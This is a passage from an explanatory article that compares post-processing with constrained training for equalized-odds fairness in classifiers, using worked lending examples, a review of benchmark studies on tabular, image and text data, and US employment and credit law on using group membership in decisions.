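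If the lender doesn't know people's groups when it decides, the probability of repayment is no longer enough. Xian and colleagues point out that the best rule under equalized odds then needs the probability of each combination of group and outcome. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, show how to use these probabilities. They begin with the most accurate classifier and work out which of its decisions to reverse. Let $p$ be the probability that its decision about a person is correct. Reversing the decision costs $\eta = 2p-1$ correct decisions on average. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ measure how far the reversal would move the gaps in false and true positive rates. Under mild conditions, the best rule reverses a decision when

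$$z_0\,\frac{f_0}{\eta} + z_1\,\frac{f_1}{\eta} > 1,$$

where the two numbers $z_0$ and $z_1$ depend on the tolerance and are the same for everybody.

Suppose reversing either of two decisions would narrow the gaps equally, and the classifier is 55% sure of one and 90% sure of the other. Reversing the first lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.1, and reversing the second lowers it by 0.8, so the rule reverses the first one first. If the features reveal each person's group with certainty, the method is again equivalent to using group-specific thresholds.

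The estimated probabilities are never exact, and errors in them reduce accuracy. For demographic parity, Chen and colleagues proved that if the estimates are off by $\epsilon$ on average, the loss in accuracy is at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, plus a term that shrinks as the validation sample grows. Cutting the average error to a quarter therefore only halves the $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ term.

Constrained training can also lose accuracy. With limited data, both the in-training and post-processing methods of Zhang and colleagues fall short of the best fair classifier. The post-processing method loses accuracy when it estimates the probabilities of outcomes and groups inaccurately. The in-training method loses accuracy when its algorithm doesn't solve the constrained problem well, and it needs more data as the models become more complex. Neither method has a general theoretical advantage on finite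 data, so researchers have to compare them experimentally.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt ran the largest comparison so far. They argue that earlier comparisons made two mistakes. Researchers usually required post-processing to equalize error rates exactly but allowed other methods to leave a gap. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so an apparent advantage in fairness could come from a better model.

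Their linear program with a tolerance fixes the first problem. For the second, Cruz and Hardt introduced unprocessing, which finds the group-specific thresholds that make a model trained to be fair as accurate as possible, with no limit on the gap. This removes much of the fairness adjustment and shows how good the underlying score is.

Suppose an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a gap of 20 points, while a fairness-trained model is 80% accurate with a gap of 5. If unprocessing raises the fairness-trained model's accuracy to 81%, the ordinary model still has the more accurate score, and adjusting it to a gap of 5 points should match or beat the fairness-trained model's original 80%. If unprocessing raises the fairness-trained model's accuracy to 83%, fairness training has produced the better score, and the lender can adopt that score and adjust it to any gap it chooses.

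The experiments used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, each with between 600,000 and 2.3 million records, and a smaller survey of medical spending. The census tasks were predicting income, commuting time, public health coverage, change of address and employment. Cruz and Hardt left out the COMPAS data because of collection errors, and the popular German credit data because they cover only 1,000 people from the 1970s.

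They tested four ordinary kinds of model: gradient-boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They also combined these with five fairness methods:

| Method | When it acts | Pairings |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 |
| Learned fair representations | Before training | 4 |
| Correlation remover | Before training | 4 |
| Exponentiated gradient | During training | 4 |
| Grid search | During training | 3 |
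| FairGBM | During training | 1 |

They trained 50 models with different randomly chosen settings for each of the 20 pairings, or 1,000 models per scenario. They ran the census tasks both with four racial groups and with only the two largest, which brought the number of scenarios to 11 and the total number of models to 11,000.

In each scenario, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, regardless of fairness. They then adjusted that model to a series of tolerances and compared the results on new data with the 1,000 original models. At every size of gap, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals. Among the other methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM gave the best trade-offs, and the two pre-processing methods did poorly.

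This is strong evidence against Vidal and Ferry's view that building the rule into training generally gives the best trade-off. Fairness methods may still be useful in training, however. With four racial groups, the most accurate models for income and health coverage were trained in the ordinary way, but those for commuting time and employment used a correlation remover, and the one for change of address used grid search. Cruz and Hardt conclude that these methods helped by producing more accurate scores. Some of them also used far more computing than ordinary training, which may partly explain the improvement. All five models were boosted trees, so a lender with a weak model can't expect the same result from adjusting its thresholds.

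The selection step also relies on an assumption that can fail. In an example by Woodworth and colleagues, unprocessing the fair rule based on the feature gives a classifier that approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, with an error rate of 10%. The model that uses only group membership has the same error rate. Under equalized odds, however, the feature-based model can be adjusted to an error rate of 20%, while the group-only model can only reach 50%. Cruz and Hardt checked pairs of their own models and found that the ranking by accuracy held at all sizes of gap. They suggest that such counterexamples don't arise on data like theirs because boosted trees come close to the ideal score there.

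The comparison also let post-processing use each person's race at the time of the decision. The result is less helpful to a lender that can't consider race when making decisions.

### A later claim on tabular data

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports the opposite result on the Adult income data. A classifier trained with the paper's fairness penalty was 83.3% accurate, compared with 80.3% for equalized-odds post-processing. The remaining gaps between men and women were about the same, at 2.3 and 2.1 percentage points respectively.

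Three points of accuracy would matter to most lenders, but the comparison may involve the second mistake that Cruz and Hardt describe. The paper also reports each method's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen high earner gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner. The AUC was 90.2% for the new method and 84.4% for post-processing. The lower figure could mean that post-processing started from a weaker score, or that randomizing the decisions lowered the AUC of a good one. The researchers could have shown how much of the advantage came from the penalty by unprocessing the new classifier and then adjusting its score to the same gap.

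### Images

Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where a model has to build its own features from pixels or words. A network trained on such data may learn to recognize a person's group and fail to learn a feature that would matter more under a fairness rule, much like the yes-or-no model that ignored the useful feature.

Chen and colleagues tested their reversal rule on the 200,000 photographs in CelebA. The networks predicted whether people had labeled a face as attractive, or as having a big nose or bags under the eyes. One set of tests compared men and women, and the other compared younger and older people. The table gives accuracy, followed by the gap between the groups in true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever is larger, in percentage points. The target gap for the reversal rule was one point. The last column shows results for a method that builds fairness into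 training.

| Label | Groups | Unadjusted | 2016 method | Reversal rule | In-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Sex | 81.9%, 23.8 | 71.7%, 3.8 | 79.3%, 4.0 | 79.1%, 6.5 |
| Attractive | Age | 82.0%, 24.7 | 71.4%, 3.4 | 76.9%, 2.0 | 79.1%, 12.4 |
| Big nose | Sex | 84.1%, 44.9 | 78.2%, 0.5 | 83.2%, 1.7 | 82.9%, 5.0 |
| Big nose | Age | 84.5%, 21.0 | 80.1%, 1.3 | 83.6%, 2.4 | 84.1%, 4.8 |
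| Bags under eyes | Sex | 85.2%, 19.0 | 80.2%, 1.7 | 83.1%, 1.7 | 83.4%, 3.0 |
| Bags under eyes | Age | 85.6%, 13.7 | 81.7%, 1.6 | 83.6%, 1.8 | 83.5%, 1.6 |

The 2016 method lost between 4 and 11 points of accuracy. The reversal rule lost much less at similar gaps, even without information about anyone's group. When Chen and colleagues loosened the reversal rule's target to 5 or 10 points where that helped, it was both more accurate and fairer than the in-training method on four of the six tasks. On the other two, neither method was better on both measures.

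The poor results of the 2016 method are surprising, because it had access to each person's group. With accurate scores, a rule that uses the actual group should do at least as well as one that uses a guess. One possible explanation is that the researchers applied the 2016 method to yes-or-no decisions, as the AIF360 software does, and so discarded the information in the scores. If so, the poor results in the table come more from discarding that information than from adjusting afterward.

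The reversal rule did worse on COMPAS, where Chen and colleagues had only 3,166 training records. Accuracy fell considerably as they tightened the tolerance, and they think this was too little data to estimate the probabilities reliably. The in-training method they compared it with also did poorly on COMPAS.

In Sakata and Fukuchi's tests, plain post-processing beat some networks trained for fairness and lost to others, but the tests used demographic parity as the fairness rule.

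All such comparisons depend partly on how well the underlying networks were trained. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared about a dozen methods with a carefully tuned ordinary network on seven image datasets, and most of the methods did not reliably beat it. Accuracy and fairness both clearly depended on the learning rate and the optimizer, the algorithm that updates a network's parameters. Training on altered copies of the images helped more consistently than most methods designed for fairness. A researcher who thoroughly tunes a new in-training method but leaves the baseline at its default settings could therefore report a gain that has little to do with the fairness constraint.

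Tan and colleagues don't settle the question about equalized odds. They selected models by the gap in overall accuracy between groups, and two groups can have equal accuracy but very different true and false positive rates. Only one of the methods they tested was post-processing.

### Text

On text, *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) has the clearest result in favor of training. It tested two kinds of classifier built on language models, one using prompts and the other using the model's internal representations, and aimed for equal opportunity across groups defined by religion, race, ethnicity and sex. For both kinds, adding a fairness penalty to the training gave better trade-offs than post-processing. Prompting the model to be fair did not lower its false positive rates.

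The paper also says that post-processing would suit language models best, except that most such methods need to know the group when the decision is made. Text classifiers seldom have this information. The result therefore applies to a harder situation than the one Cruz and Hardt tested, so it doesn't contradict their finding.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches on income records and on data from Brazil's national school exam, under equalized odds. They trained with their in-training method until the gap fell below a set level, such as 15 points on the exam data, and then post-processed the result. This brought slight gains in some cases, but the results usually fell between those of the two methods used alone, as one would expect if both methods were already approaching the same frontier. Woodworth and colleagues recommended a similar sequence, but for classifiers that give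 only yes-or-no answers, where training can contribute more.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

The evidence favors adjusting decisions after training when a lender has tabular records, a well-trained probability score and permission to use group membership. The case for constrained training is strong when the model gives only yes-or-no outputs or is very small. It remains unclear which approach is better for large image and text networks, or for decisions made without group data.

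Repeating Cruz and Hardt's study on images and text could settle much of this. Every method would need the same amount of tuning and computing. The researchers would unprocess all the models, adjust them to the same series of equalized-odds tolerances, and compare them on new cases. They would need to rank the models trained without any fairness method separately, because otherwise post-processing could get credit for the success of a fairness-trained model. They would also need to run the comparison twice, once with the group available to every method at decision time and once with it hidden from every method.

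Xian and colleagues' set-up for language models would be a good starting point, because all their fairness algorithms worked from the same fixed model, so none had the advantage of a better one. That design tests only what happens after the network has built its features. To find out whether a fairness constraint helps a network build better features, researchers would also have to train whole networks with and without the constraint. If the constrained networks were still more accurate than the best ordinary scores adjusted to the same fairness tolerance, the advantage would have to come from something those scores had missed.

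## Which changes of priority need a new model?

An organization can usually meet a stricter tolerance, weigh the two kinds of error differently, or adopt another fairness criterion by post-processing, with scores and records it already has. Protecting another group requires new group labels but often no new model. Redefining the outcome to be predicted usually requires a new model, and removing a feature almost always does.

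Training with Lagrangian constraints fixes the criterion, the tolerance and the costs before it fits the parameters, so in principle each of the six changes requires retraining. If the constrained model gives a usable score, though, an organization can adjust that score like any other instead. Cruz and Hardt unprocessed models trained with exponentiated gradient and FairGBM on census income data, and the results had about the same accuracy and gaps as ordinary models. The comparison below concerns an organization that wants to keep the rule inside the training.

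### A stricter tolerance

Suppose a regulator cuts the largest allowed gap in each error rate from five percentage points to two. In post-processing, the organization changes only that number in the linear program and solves it again on the same sample. The ROC curves, base rates and cost ratio stay the same. For the first lender, at a cost ratio of four, profit falls from about 356 units to 302. The lender now approves about 73 of the 150 people in group $b$ who scored 0.5, up from 33.

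The new thresholds can miss their target if the sample is small or the gap was already close to zero. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations. On agricultural data, the gap in rates of positive decisions grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points after the adjustment. The paper advises measuring the gap before adjusting and checking each model's result afterwards.

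A model trained with fairness constraints has to be retrained on the same records, and even then it may not meet the policy's target. Cruz and Hardt found that the gaps between groups varied widely across their fairness-trained models, while post-processing came closer to the tolerance they had set.

The reductions algorithm can sometimes make retraining unnecessary, because it produces a series of classifiers. An organization that has stored them can use a linear program to look for a new mixture without training. In the earlier example of two models with gaps of 20 and 5 points, the best mixture for a tolerance of 8 points uses the first model a fifth of the time and makes 11.6 errors per hundred. No mixture of the two can meet a tolerance of 3 points, so the organization would have to train again.

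### A new cost ratio

The second lender, whose model gives only yes or no, shows how abruptly a change in costs can act. Half of its 6,400 applicants would repay, and under exact equalized odds its best option is always one of three: refuse everyone, accept everyone, or use the randomized rule worked out earlier, which refuses 1,200 repayers and approves 500 defaulters. Write $c$ for the cost of a default, counted in lost customers. The total costs are then

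$$\text{refuse everyone: } 3{,}200, \qquad \text{randomized rule: } 1{,}200 + 500c, \qquad \text{accept everyone: } 3{,}200c.$$

A new cost ratio changes only which of the three options is cheapest, so the lender needs no new data and almost no computation. The first two costs are equal at $c = 4$, so the best rule refuses everyone once a false positive costs more than four times as much as a false negative. The last two costs are equal at $c = 4/9$, so the best rule accepts everyone once a false negative costs more than 2.25 times as much as a false positive. Few lenders would weigh false negatives that heavily, but a clinic deciding whom to call in for a cheap scan might.

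A small revision to the cost ratio can therefore have a huge effect. The lender makes 2,500 loans at a ratio of 3.9 but none at 4.1.

Above a ratio of four, the lender would stop lending to group A even without the equalized odds rule, which extends that refusal to group B. The choice within each group is all or nothing only because the lender has no score.

Suppose the vendor now releases the score behind the model's acceptances:

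| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| A | 0.70 | 800 | 560 | 240 |
| B | 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| B | 0.75 | 520 | 390 | 130 |

At a cost ratio of five, the lender can approve everyone in group A who scored 0.90. In group B it can approve everyone who scored 0.95 and 200 of the 520 people who scored 0.75, chosen by lot. Each group then has 720 approved repayers and 80 approved defaulters, so equalized odds holds exactly. If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses five, the profits are as follows:

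| What the lender can use | No fairness rule | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Only yes or no | 160 | 0 |
| The score | 740 | 640 |

The fairness rule leaves the lender 100 units worse off when it has the score. Losing the score leaves it 580 units worse off with no fairness rule and 640 units worse off under equalized odds. If the lender has the score, lending under equalized odds remains worthwhile until a default is nine times as bad as a lost customer.

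A fall in the cost ratio lowers the best threshold, perhaps into a range of scores where the lender has never made a loan and so has no repayment records. The lender then needs repayment data from elsewhere, such as a credit agency, or a trial in which it lends to some of these applicants.

In constrained training, the multipliers balance the gaps against an error term that includes the cost ratio. If the ratio changes, the old multipliers are no longer right, so the reductions algorithm would have to reweight every defaulter's record and start its rounds again. Moving the finished model's threshold instead is risky, because training enforced the rule only at the original threshold. Raising a common threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 may exclude many more people in one group than in the other and reopen the gap that training had closed.

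### A different criterion

Post-processing changes the criterion by replacing the constraints in the linear program. Jiang and Dobriban show that each group's true positive rate, false positive rate and base rate are enough for all the common criteria. Demographic parity, equal accuracy and predictive parity depend on the base rate, but equal opportunity and equalized odds don't. A sample that records scores, groups and outcomes therefore has the data needed to switch between any of them, though a switch isn't always possible.

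Switching to predictive parity, an equal repayment rate among approved people across groups, may require a new model. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) proves that post-processing a calibrated score cannot achieve this in general. The proof uses the fact that, with a calibrated score, the share of approved people who repay equals their average score. Suppose everyone in one group has a score of 0.6 and everyone in the other has a score of 0.4. Whether the lender approves people by threshold or by lottery, 60% of those approved repay in the first group and 40% in the second.

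Canetti and colleagues call this example "somewhat contrived", because each group has only one score. If every group has the same two or more score values, separate thresholds can equalize the repayment rate of approved people across groups. The lender can choose any common rate between the highest base rate and the highest score, but it may have to decide at random for people exactly at a threshold.

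The result can still be hard to defend. The first lender has scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in both groups, so it can aim for a repayment rate of 80%. In group $b$, it approves the 300 people who scored 0.9 and 100 of the 150 who scored 0.5. Group $a$ has many more high scorers, so to bring its average down to 80%, the lender has to approve everyone who scored 0.9 or 0.5 and about 64 people who scored 0.1. It would then approve some people in the better-off group with a 10% chance of repaying and refuse some people in the other group with a 50% chance. Canetti and colleagues found the same tendency in the COMPAS data, where equalizing this rate produced a more permissive rule for white defendants.

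They also proved that thresholds can't always equalize both predictive values, which are the share of accepted people with the positive outcome and the share of refused people with the negative one. In their example, two groups have the same base rate of one half, but one group's scores cluster around the middle. At a common threshold in the upper half, the clustered group has a lower share of positives among its acceptances, so it needs a stricter threshold to match the other group. But a stricter threshold refuses more people with the positive outcome, which lowers the share of negatives among the group's refusals, and that share was already lower than the other group's.

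One remedy is to let the classifier defer some cases to another decision maker. If the organization sets two thresholds for each group and defers the cases that score between them, it can equalize both predictive values among the cases the classifier decides. With a more complex rule for deferring cases, it can equalize both error rates as well. Canetti and colleagues point out that this guarantees nothing about the whole process, which includes the decisions on deferred cases.

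A new criterion may also be added to the old one. Jiang and Dobriban tried to keep the gaps in approval rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and predictive value all within five percentage points. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on COMPAS, and from 79% to 69% on census income records with five groups. The first three gaps met the target on average, and the gap in predictive value was about seven points on both datasets, which is within the sampling error of the target. A hypothetical method with access to the test outcomes reached only 62% accuracy on COMPAS and 69% on the census records, so a better adjustment of the same score would have gained little.

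Post-processing for demographic parity alone kept accuracy at 67% on COMPAS and 78% on the income data, but widened the gap in predictive value from 7 to 15 points on COMPAS and from 23 to 35 on the income data. An organization that replaces one criterion with another will probably do worse on the first.

Some combinations are even worse. In another test on the income data, Jiang and Dobriban required equal opportunity, predictive parity and an equal share of would-be positives among refused people, all within ten points. Accuracy dropped from 78% to about 57%. The gap in approval rates, which the policy no longer limited, doubled from 24 to 48 points.

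If no rule meets all the tolerances, the method searches for the smallest common factor by which to multiply them so that one does. This was seldom necessary in the experiments, and when it was, the factor was around 1.04, which turns a tolerance of 5 points into 5.2. Before making a combination of tolerances compulsory, a regulator could use the same calculation to check whether it is achievable with a lender's existing score.

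Constrained training can handle most of these criteria too, but each switch needs a new run. Predictive value is awkward here as well. Cotter and colleagues write a minimum of 80%, for example, as

$$\text{approved repayers} - 0.8 \times \text{approved people} \ge 0.$$

If this holds on the training data, the repayment rate there is at least 80%. On new data the constraint may fail slightly, and even a slight failure can put the repayment rate far below 80% if the lender approves few applicants. Suppose the left side falls short by 1% of all applicants. The repayment rate is then 78% if the lender approves half of all applicants, but 60% if it approves only one in twenty.

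### A newly protected group

The lender can keep its model if the law starts protecting a group the lender has never tracked, or if the lender wants to check women and men separately within each racial group. For post-processing, it then needs the new group label for each case in the sample and, in the method's usual form, for each new applicant. It also draws a new ROC curve for each group.

The new groups can reveal large gaps. In Cruz and Hardt's income data, the most accurate model had an equalized-odds gap of 16 points between the two largest racial groups and 38 points across four groups. On the other four census tasks, the gaps with two groups were below 10 points before any adjustment, and two were below one point. An organization that compares only its two largest groups may therefore think it has almost nothing to correct.

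If the score predicts poorly for the new group, exact equalized odds gives every other group the same poor error rates. A new model with more useful information about that group may then be better, even though the rule doesn't require one.

Combining attributes such as race and sex quickly produces small samples. In a file of 10,000 people, a racial group that makes up 2% of the total contains about 100 women. If 10% of them have the positive outcome, the women's true positive rate is based on ten people, and each one changes it by ten points. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that adjusting a model on census data appeared to widen the gap in positive decisions from 30.2 to 37.3 points. Among groups with at least 30 test records, however, the gap after the adjustment was 7.8 points. The method of Globus-Harris and colleagues, which uses one number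 per group, eases the problem for overlapping groups but protects small groups less.

In constrained training, the organization adds constraints for the new group and retrains the model. The reductions algorithm needs four constraints per group for equalized odds, so dividing four racial groups by sex creates eight groups and requires 32 constraints. The training records need the new group label, but new applicants' records may not need it. Small groups are at least as troublesome here, because a flexible model can satisfy a constraint by memorizing the group's few records.

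### A new outcome or a banned feature

A lender whose model predicts whether people avoid default may later decide that "repaid" should mean never falling a month behind. The lender can refit the groups' thresholds to the new definition if it has a sample in which it knows the new outcome, since the 2016 method works with any score and any recorded outcome. Suppose that, among people who scored 0.9, 80% of those in group $a$ never fall behind but only 70% of those in group $b$. The score is then no longer calibrated for the new outcome, and the lender has to re-estimate what each score means in each group.

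This repairs the fairness figures but can't add information. If the old score barely distinguishes punctual payers from late ones, equalized odds will again push the lender toward refusing or accepting everyone. The earlier check for imperfect scores applies here too, with the new outcome in place of the old one. If the second model predicts the new outcome much better than the old score and group alone do, the lender should replace the old model.

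Constrained training also has to start again, but it can make good use of a few new labels. Cotter and colleagues describe a shop with many records of customers who clicked on an advertisement and visited its website, but few records of customers who then bought something. They suggest training on the large set while requiring a minimum accuracy on the purchases. Google's task with expert labels, described earlier, worked on the same principle. It is probably the closest tested case to a change of outcome, though its small set contained better labels for the same question.

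Banning a feature calls for a new model. If the law forbids lenders to use a person's postcode, a lender can't comply by changing thresholds, because the postcode has already shaped the score. It has to train a new model without the postcode and then calculate new thresholds. As a stopgap, it could enter the same postcode for everybody, but the model's other parameters were fitted alongside real postcodes, so its scores would need recalibrating, and a regulator might still reject the arrangement. A model trained with constraints has the same problem. If the banned feature is the protected attribute itself, post-processing may lose the group information it needs to pick a threshold.

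### How long the changes take

In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, each training job ran on a single processor core. Half the jobs finished within 10.3 minutes, but slow methods such as exponentiated gradient raised the average to 112 minutes. Exponentiated gradient and grid search also needed 64 gigabytes of memory instead of 16. Training all 11,000 models took 20,526 core-hours, or about two weeks on a 64-core machine.

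As a rough example, suppose a plain model trains in ten minutes and a committee wants to compare 20 tolerances. Once the first model is trained, post-processing would take a minute or two for all 20, if the organization has saved the sample's scores. Exponentiated gradient takes 10 to 100 times as long as plain training for each tolerance, so it would need between 33 hours and two weeks on one core. FairGBM would need not much more than three hours.

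None of these times is prohibitive for a bank with ordinary tables of data. Getting a new model approved may be a bigger obstacle than training it. Jiang and Dobriban mention governance, along with cost and delay, as reasons organizations avoid retraining, particularly in regulated fields such as credit, hiring and healthcare. New thresholds also need review, but reviewers can see exactly what has changed.

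### Decisions that flip

Churn is the share of people whose decision changes when a new classifier replaces an old one. Cotter and colleagues argue for keeping it low because high churn can confuse users and disrupt other systems that rely on the decisions. They add that it makes testing more expensive, because testers often collect new labels only for the cases where the two classifiers' decisions differ.

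Moving the thresholds without changing the scores can change only the decisions for people whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds. Retraining can change anyone's decision because it can change anyone's score. Two models with the same accuracy and the same gaps between groups may still disagree about many individuals.

Randomized rules cause churn even when the policy stays the same. Under equalized odds at a cost ratio of four, the first lender approves eight ninths of the 600 people in group $a$ who scored 0.9 and two thirds of the 150 in group $b$ who scored 0.5. If the same 2,000 people applied again and the lender drew new lots, about 185 of them (9%) would get a different answer.

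The lender can avoid this by giving each person a permanent random number between 0 and 1 and approving those whose number is below the required probability. Suppose that under equal opportunity it approved three quarters of those 600 people and nobody who scored 0.5, and it then switches to equalized odds. The decisions would change for about 183 people with permanent numbers, compared with about 283 if the lender drew lots again.

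An organization can also limit churn directly. For $N$ people and a cap $\kappa$, the condition is

$$\frac{(\text{old refusals now approved}) + (\text{old approvals now refused})}{N} \le \kappa.$$

This cap is a rate constraint, because it limits how often the new classifier approves one set of people and refuses another. It doesn't require outcomes, so the organization can apply it to a large file of unlabeled cases. Cotter and colleagues propose it for training, and it can also be added to the linear program used in post-processing. They also suggest a version that counts only changes to correct decisions, which does require outcomes. The cap can differ between places, for example if checking changed decisions costs more in Norway than in Vietnam.

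A cap on churn can have the unpleasant side effect of narrowing the gaps by refusing more people in one group without approving more in the other. Suppose the first lender still uses one threshold of 0.8 for everyone, with gaps of 22.5 points in true positive rates and 10 points in false positive rates. It wants to make the larger gap as small as possible while changing the decisions for at most 5% of applicants, or 100 people. The best way is to refuse 100 people in group $a$ who each have a 90% chance of repaying. Both gaps fall to 7.5 points, but no additional people in group $b$ get loans.

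Cotter and colleagues describe a further constraint that would prevent this, "no lost benefits", which requires the new classifier to approve each group at least as often as the old one did. The lender would then have to use its 100 flips to approve people in group $b$ who scored 0.5. The gap in true positive rates would fall only to 10 points, while the gap in false positive rates would fall to 1.7 points. Profit would be 300 units, compared with 400 if the lender refused people in group $a$. A related constraint, "not worse off", protects each group's accuracy instead of its approval rate.

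Jiang and Dobriban report that their method intervened in about 6% of COMPAS decisions and 3% of income decisions. They count changes from a mixture of thresholds that their algorithm has already chosen, so the share of decisions that differ from the original classifier's could be much higher.

### What past data leave out

Scenario analysis tells a lender what each policy would have done to past applicants. Future applicants may behave differently because of the policy. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* models people who decide whether to comply with some requirement, such as paying their taxes or qualifying for a benefit, knowing how a classifier will judge them. If a favorable decision is worth $r$ to them, they comply when the cost of doing so is at most

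$$r \times (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}).$$

The difference between the two rates measures how much compliance improves a person's chances of getting a loan. In the second lender's original model, the difference was 0.6 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Equalized odds lowers it to about 0.47 in both. Suppose someone deciding whether to keep up their current payments values a future loan at \$2,000. Under the original model, the effort was worthwhile if it cost up to \$1,200 in group A or \$1,000 in group B. Under equalized odds, the limit is about \$940 for everyone, so some people in both groups would stop paying. If a higher cost ratio makes the lender refuse everyone, the incentive disappears.

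The base rates would then shift, which would change the lender's profit and the repayment rate among approved borrowers. The policy would therefore make the figures that the lender used to choose it out of date.

The paper also proves that equalized odds and predictive parity, which conflict when base rates differ, can hold together if the institution may set different stakes for different groups, such as different fines or benefits. Changing what a decision is worth to people changes how many of them comply, and so changes the base rates. Suppose the cost of compliance averages zero in one group and one unit in the other, with the same bell-shaped spread. Half of the first group complies with no reward. To get half of the second group to comply, the institution has to set the stakes at $r = 1/(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$ for that group. Two people with the same decision would then face different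 consequences, which many would consider a new unfairness. The model also doesn't suit classifiers that judge something people can no longer change, such as a criminal record or a medical condition.

Decisions can change people's prospects even if nobody anticipates the decisions. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) is the standard reference for the finding that a fairness rule chosen on fixed data may not help a disadvantaged group and may even harm it. Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 100. Someone with a 50% chance of repaying loses 25 points on average by getting a loan. Under equalized odds, the first lender approves 100 such people in group $b$, so their average credit score falls by 25 points.

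The later effects can also favor the fairer policy. With the same figures, a loan to someone with a 75% chance of repaying on average gains that person 12.5 points and loses money for a lender with a cost ratio of four. If that person comes back as a better customer, the lender may recover the loss. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when this would make a fairer policy better for both sides. They took policies that were each optimal on past data for some weight on fairness, and compared how each performed on the population it would produce.

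The answer depends on what fairness means. If it means improving the position of the worst-off group, giving it more weight never lowers any group's approval rate. Some extra weight then benefits both sides if approving disadvantaged people at the lender's break-even point makes them cheaper to serve later than refusing them would. If fairness means equalizing the groups, the policy may refuse more people in the better-off group. For both sides to benefit, the lender's later gains from the disadvantaged group must then also exceed its losses from the other group. On credit-score data from the company FICO, when the lender counted only the results of loans it made, policies with a small weight on fairness were worse for both sides than fairer ones.

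Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender that judges its policies by accuracy can appear to do better because people's prospects have worsened. If borrowers default and their scores collapse, the lender can easily make the correct decision to refuse them next time.

These effects are also a problem for constrained training, because it uses the same past records. Thresholds are quicker to correct than models, but the effects may take years to show in repayment data.

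### The six changes compared

The table assumes that the organization has a score and knows each person's group when it decides.

| Change | What post-processing recomputes | New data it needs | When post-processing fails | Model trained with Lagrangian constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter tolerance | Thresholds and lotteries | None | The sample is too small to measure the gap | Retrain on the same records, or remix stored classifiers if one is fair enough |
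| New cost ratio | Thresholds and lotteries | None, unless the threshold enters a range with no recorded outcomes | Only yes-or-no outputs are available, so the best rule may treat everyone alike | Retrain with new weights; moving the old threshold can reopen the gap |
| Different criterion | The constraints, then the thresholds | Usually none | The score can't satisfy the rule, or several rules together cost too much accuracy | Retrain; limits on predictive value may not hold for new people |
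| Newly protected or intersecting group | An ROC curve and thresholds for each group | Group labels for the sample and for new applicants | The group is very small, or the score predicts poorly for it | Retrain with added constraints and group labels for the training records |
| New definition of the outcome | The meaning of each score, then the thresholds | A sample with the new outcome | The old score says little about the new outcome | Retrain; a few new labels can steer a large old dataset |
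| Banned feature | Thresholds, after training a new model | None, if the other features are on file | Always, if the old model stays | Retrain without the feature |

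## Can group membership be used at decision time?

Equalized-odds post-processing in its usual form sets different cutoffs for different groups, which American employers and lenders generally may not do by race or sex. At a cost ratio of four, the first lender approves two thirds of the people in group $b$ who scored 0.5 and nobody in group $a$ with that score, so it can't apply the rule to someone who scored 0.5 without knowing their group.

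A model trained under a constraint can make decisions without using group membership, which it needs only during training. This helps legally only if the law prohibits using group membership in the decision itself but allows designing the model with groups in mind.

### Employment tests

In the 1980s, American public employment offices referred people to jobs using an aptitude test on which minority applicants scored substantially lower on average. The offices adjusted for this by reporting each person's percentile within their own racial group. A committee of the National Academies recommended continuing to adjust scores, possibly in this way, but Congress banned such adjustments in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

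Subsection (l) of section 2000e-2 in title 42 of the U.S. Code (1995) bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Separate thresholds for these groups are therefore illegal on an ordinary hiring test.

The ban's scope is less settled. Lawyers can dispute whether a hiring model's output counts as an employment-related test. Portland State University's course outline *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* describes the ban as open to interpretation and gives a reading under which an employer may consider group membership if doing so makes the test more accurate without increasing its adverse impact. Equalized-odds thresholds would not qualify even under that reading, because they usually reduce accuracy.

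### Credit

Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, is at least as strict. Its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. Lenders must also judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards.

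Age is different because a statistically sound scoring system may use it, as long as age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. Any system may favor those applicants. A lender could therefore lower the threshold for older applicants to equalize error rates, but couldn't raise it for that purpose.

Many lenders don't have the data in any case. Outside mortgage lending, the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* restricts lenders from requesting characteristics such as race. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the regulation, kept this ban in 2003 but added an exception for lenders that test themselves for discrimination. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, lenders may not evaluate creditworthiness using data reserved for such tests. Most mortgage lenders, however, must collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, as the CFPB's *Comment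 for 1002.5* explains.

Constrained training has this problem too. A credit-card company that can't ask about race has no reliable group labels for its training records, and using labels from a self-test to build its scoring model would be legally risky.

### Disparate impact since 2025

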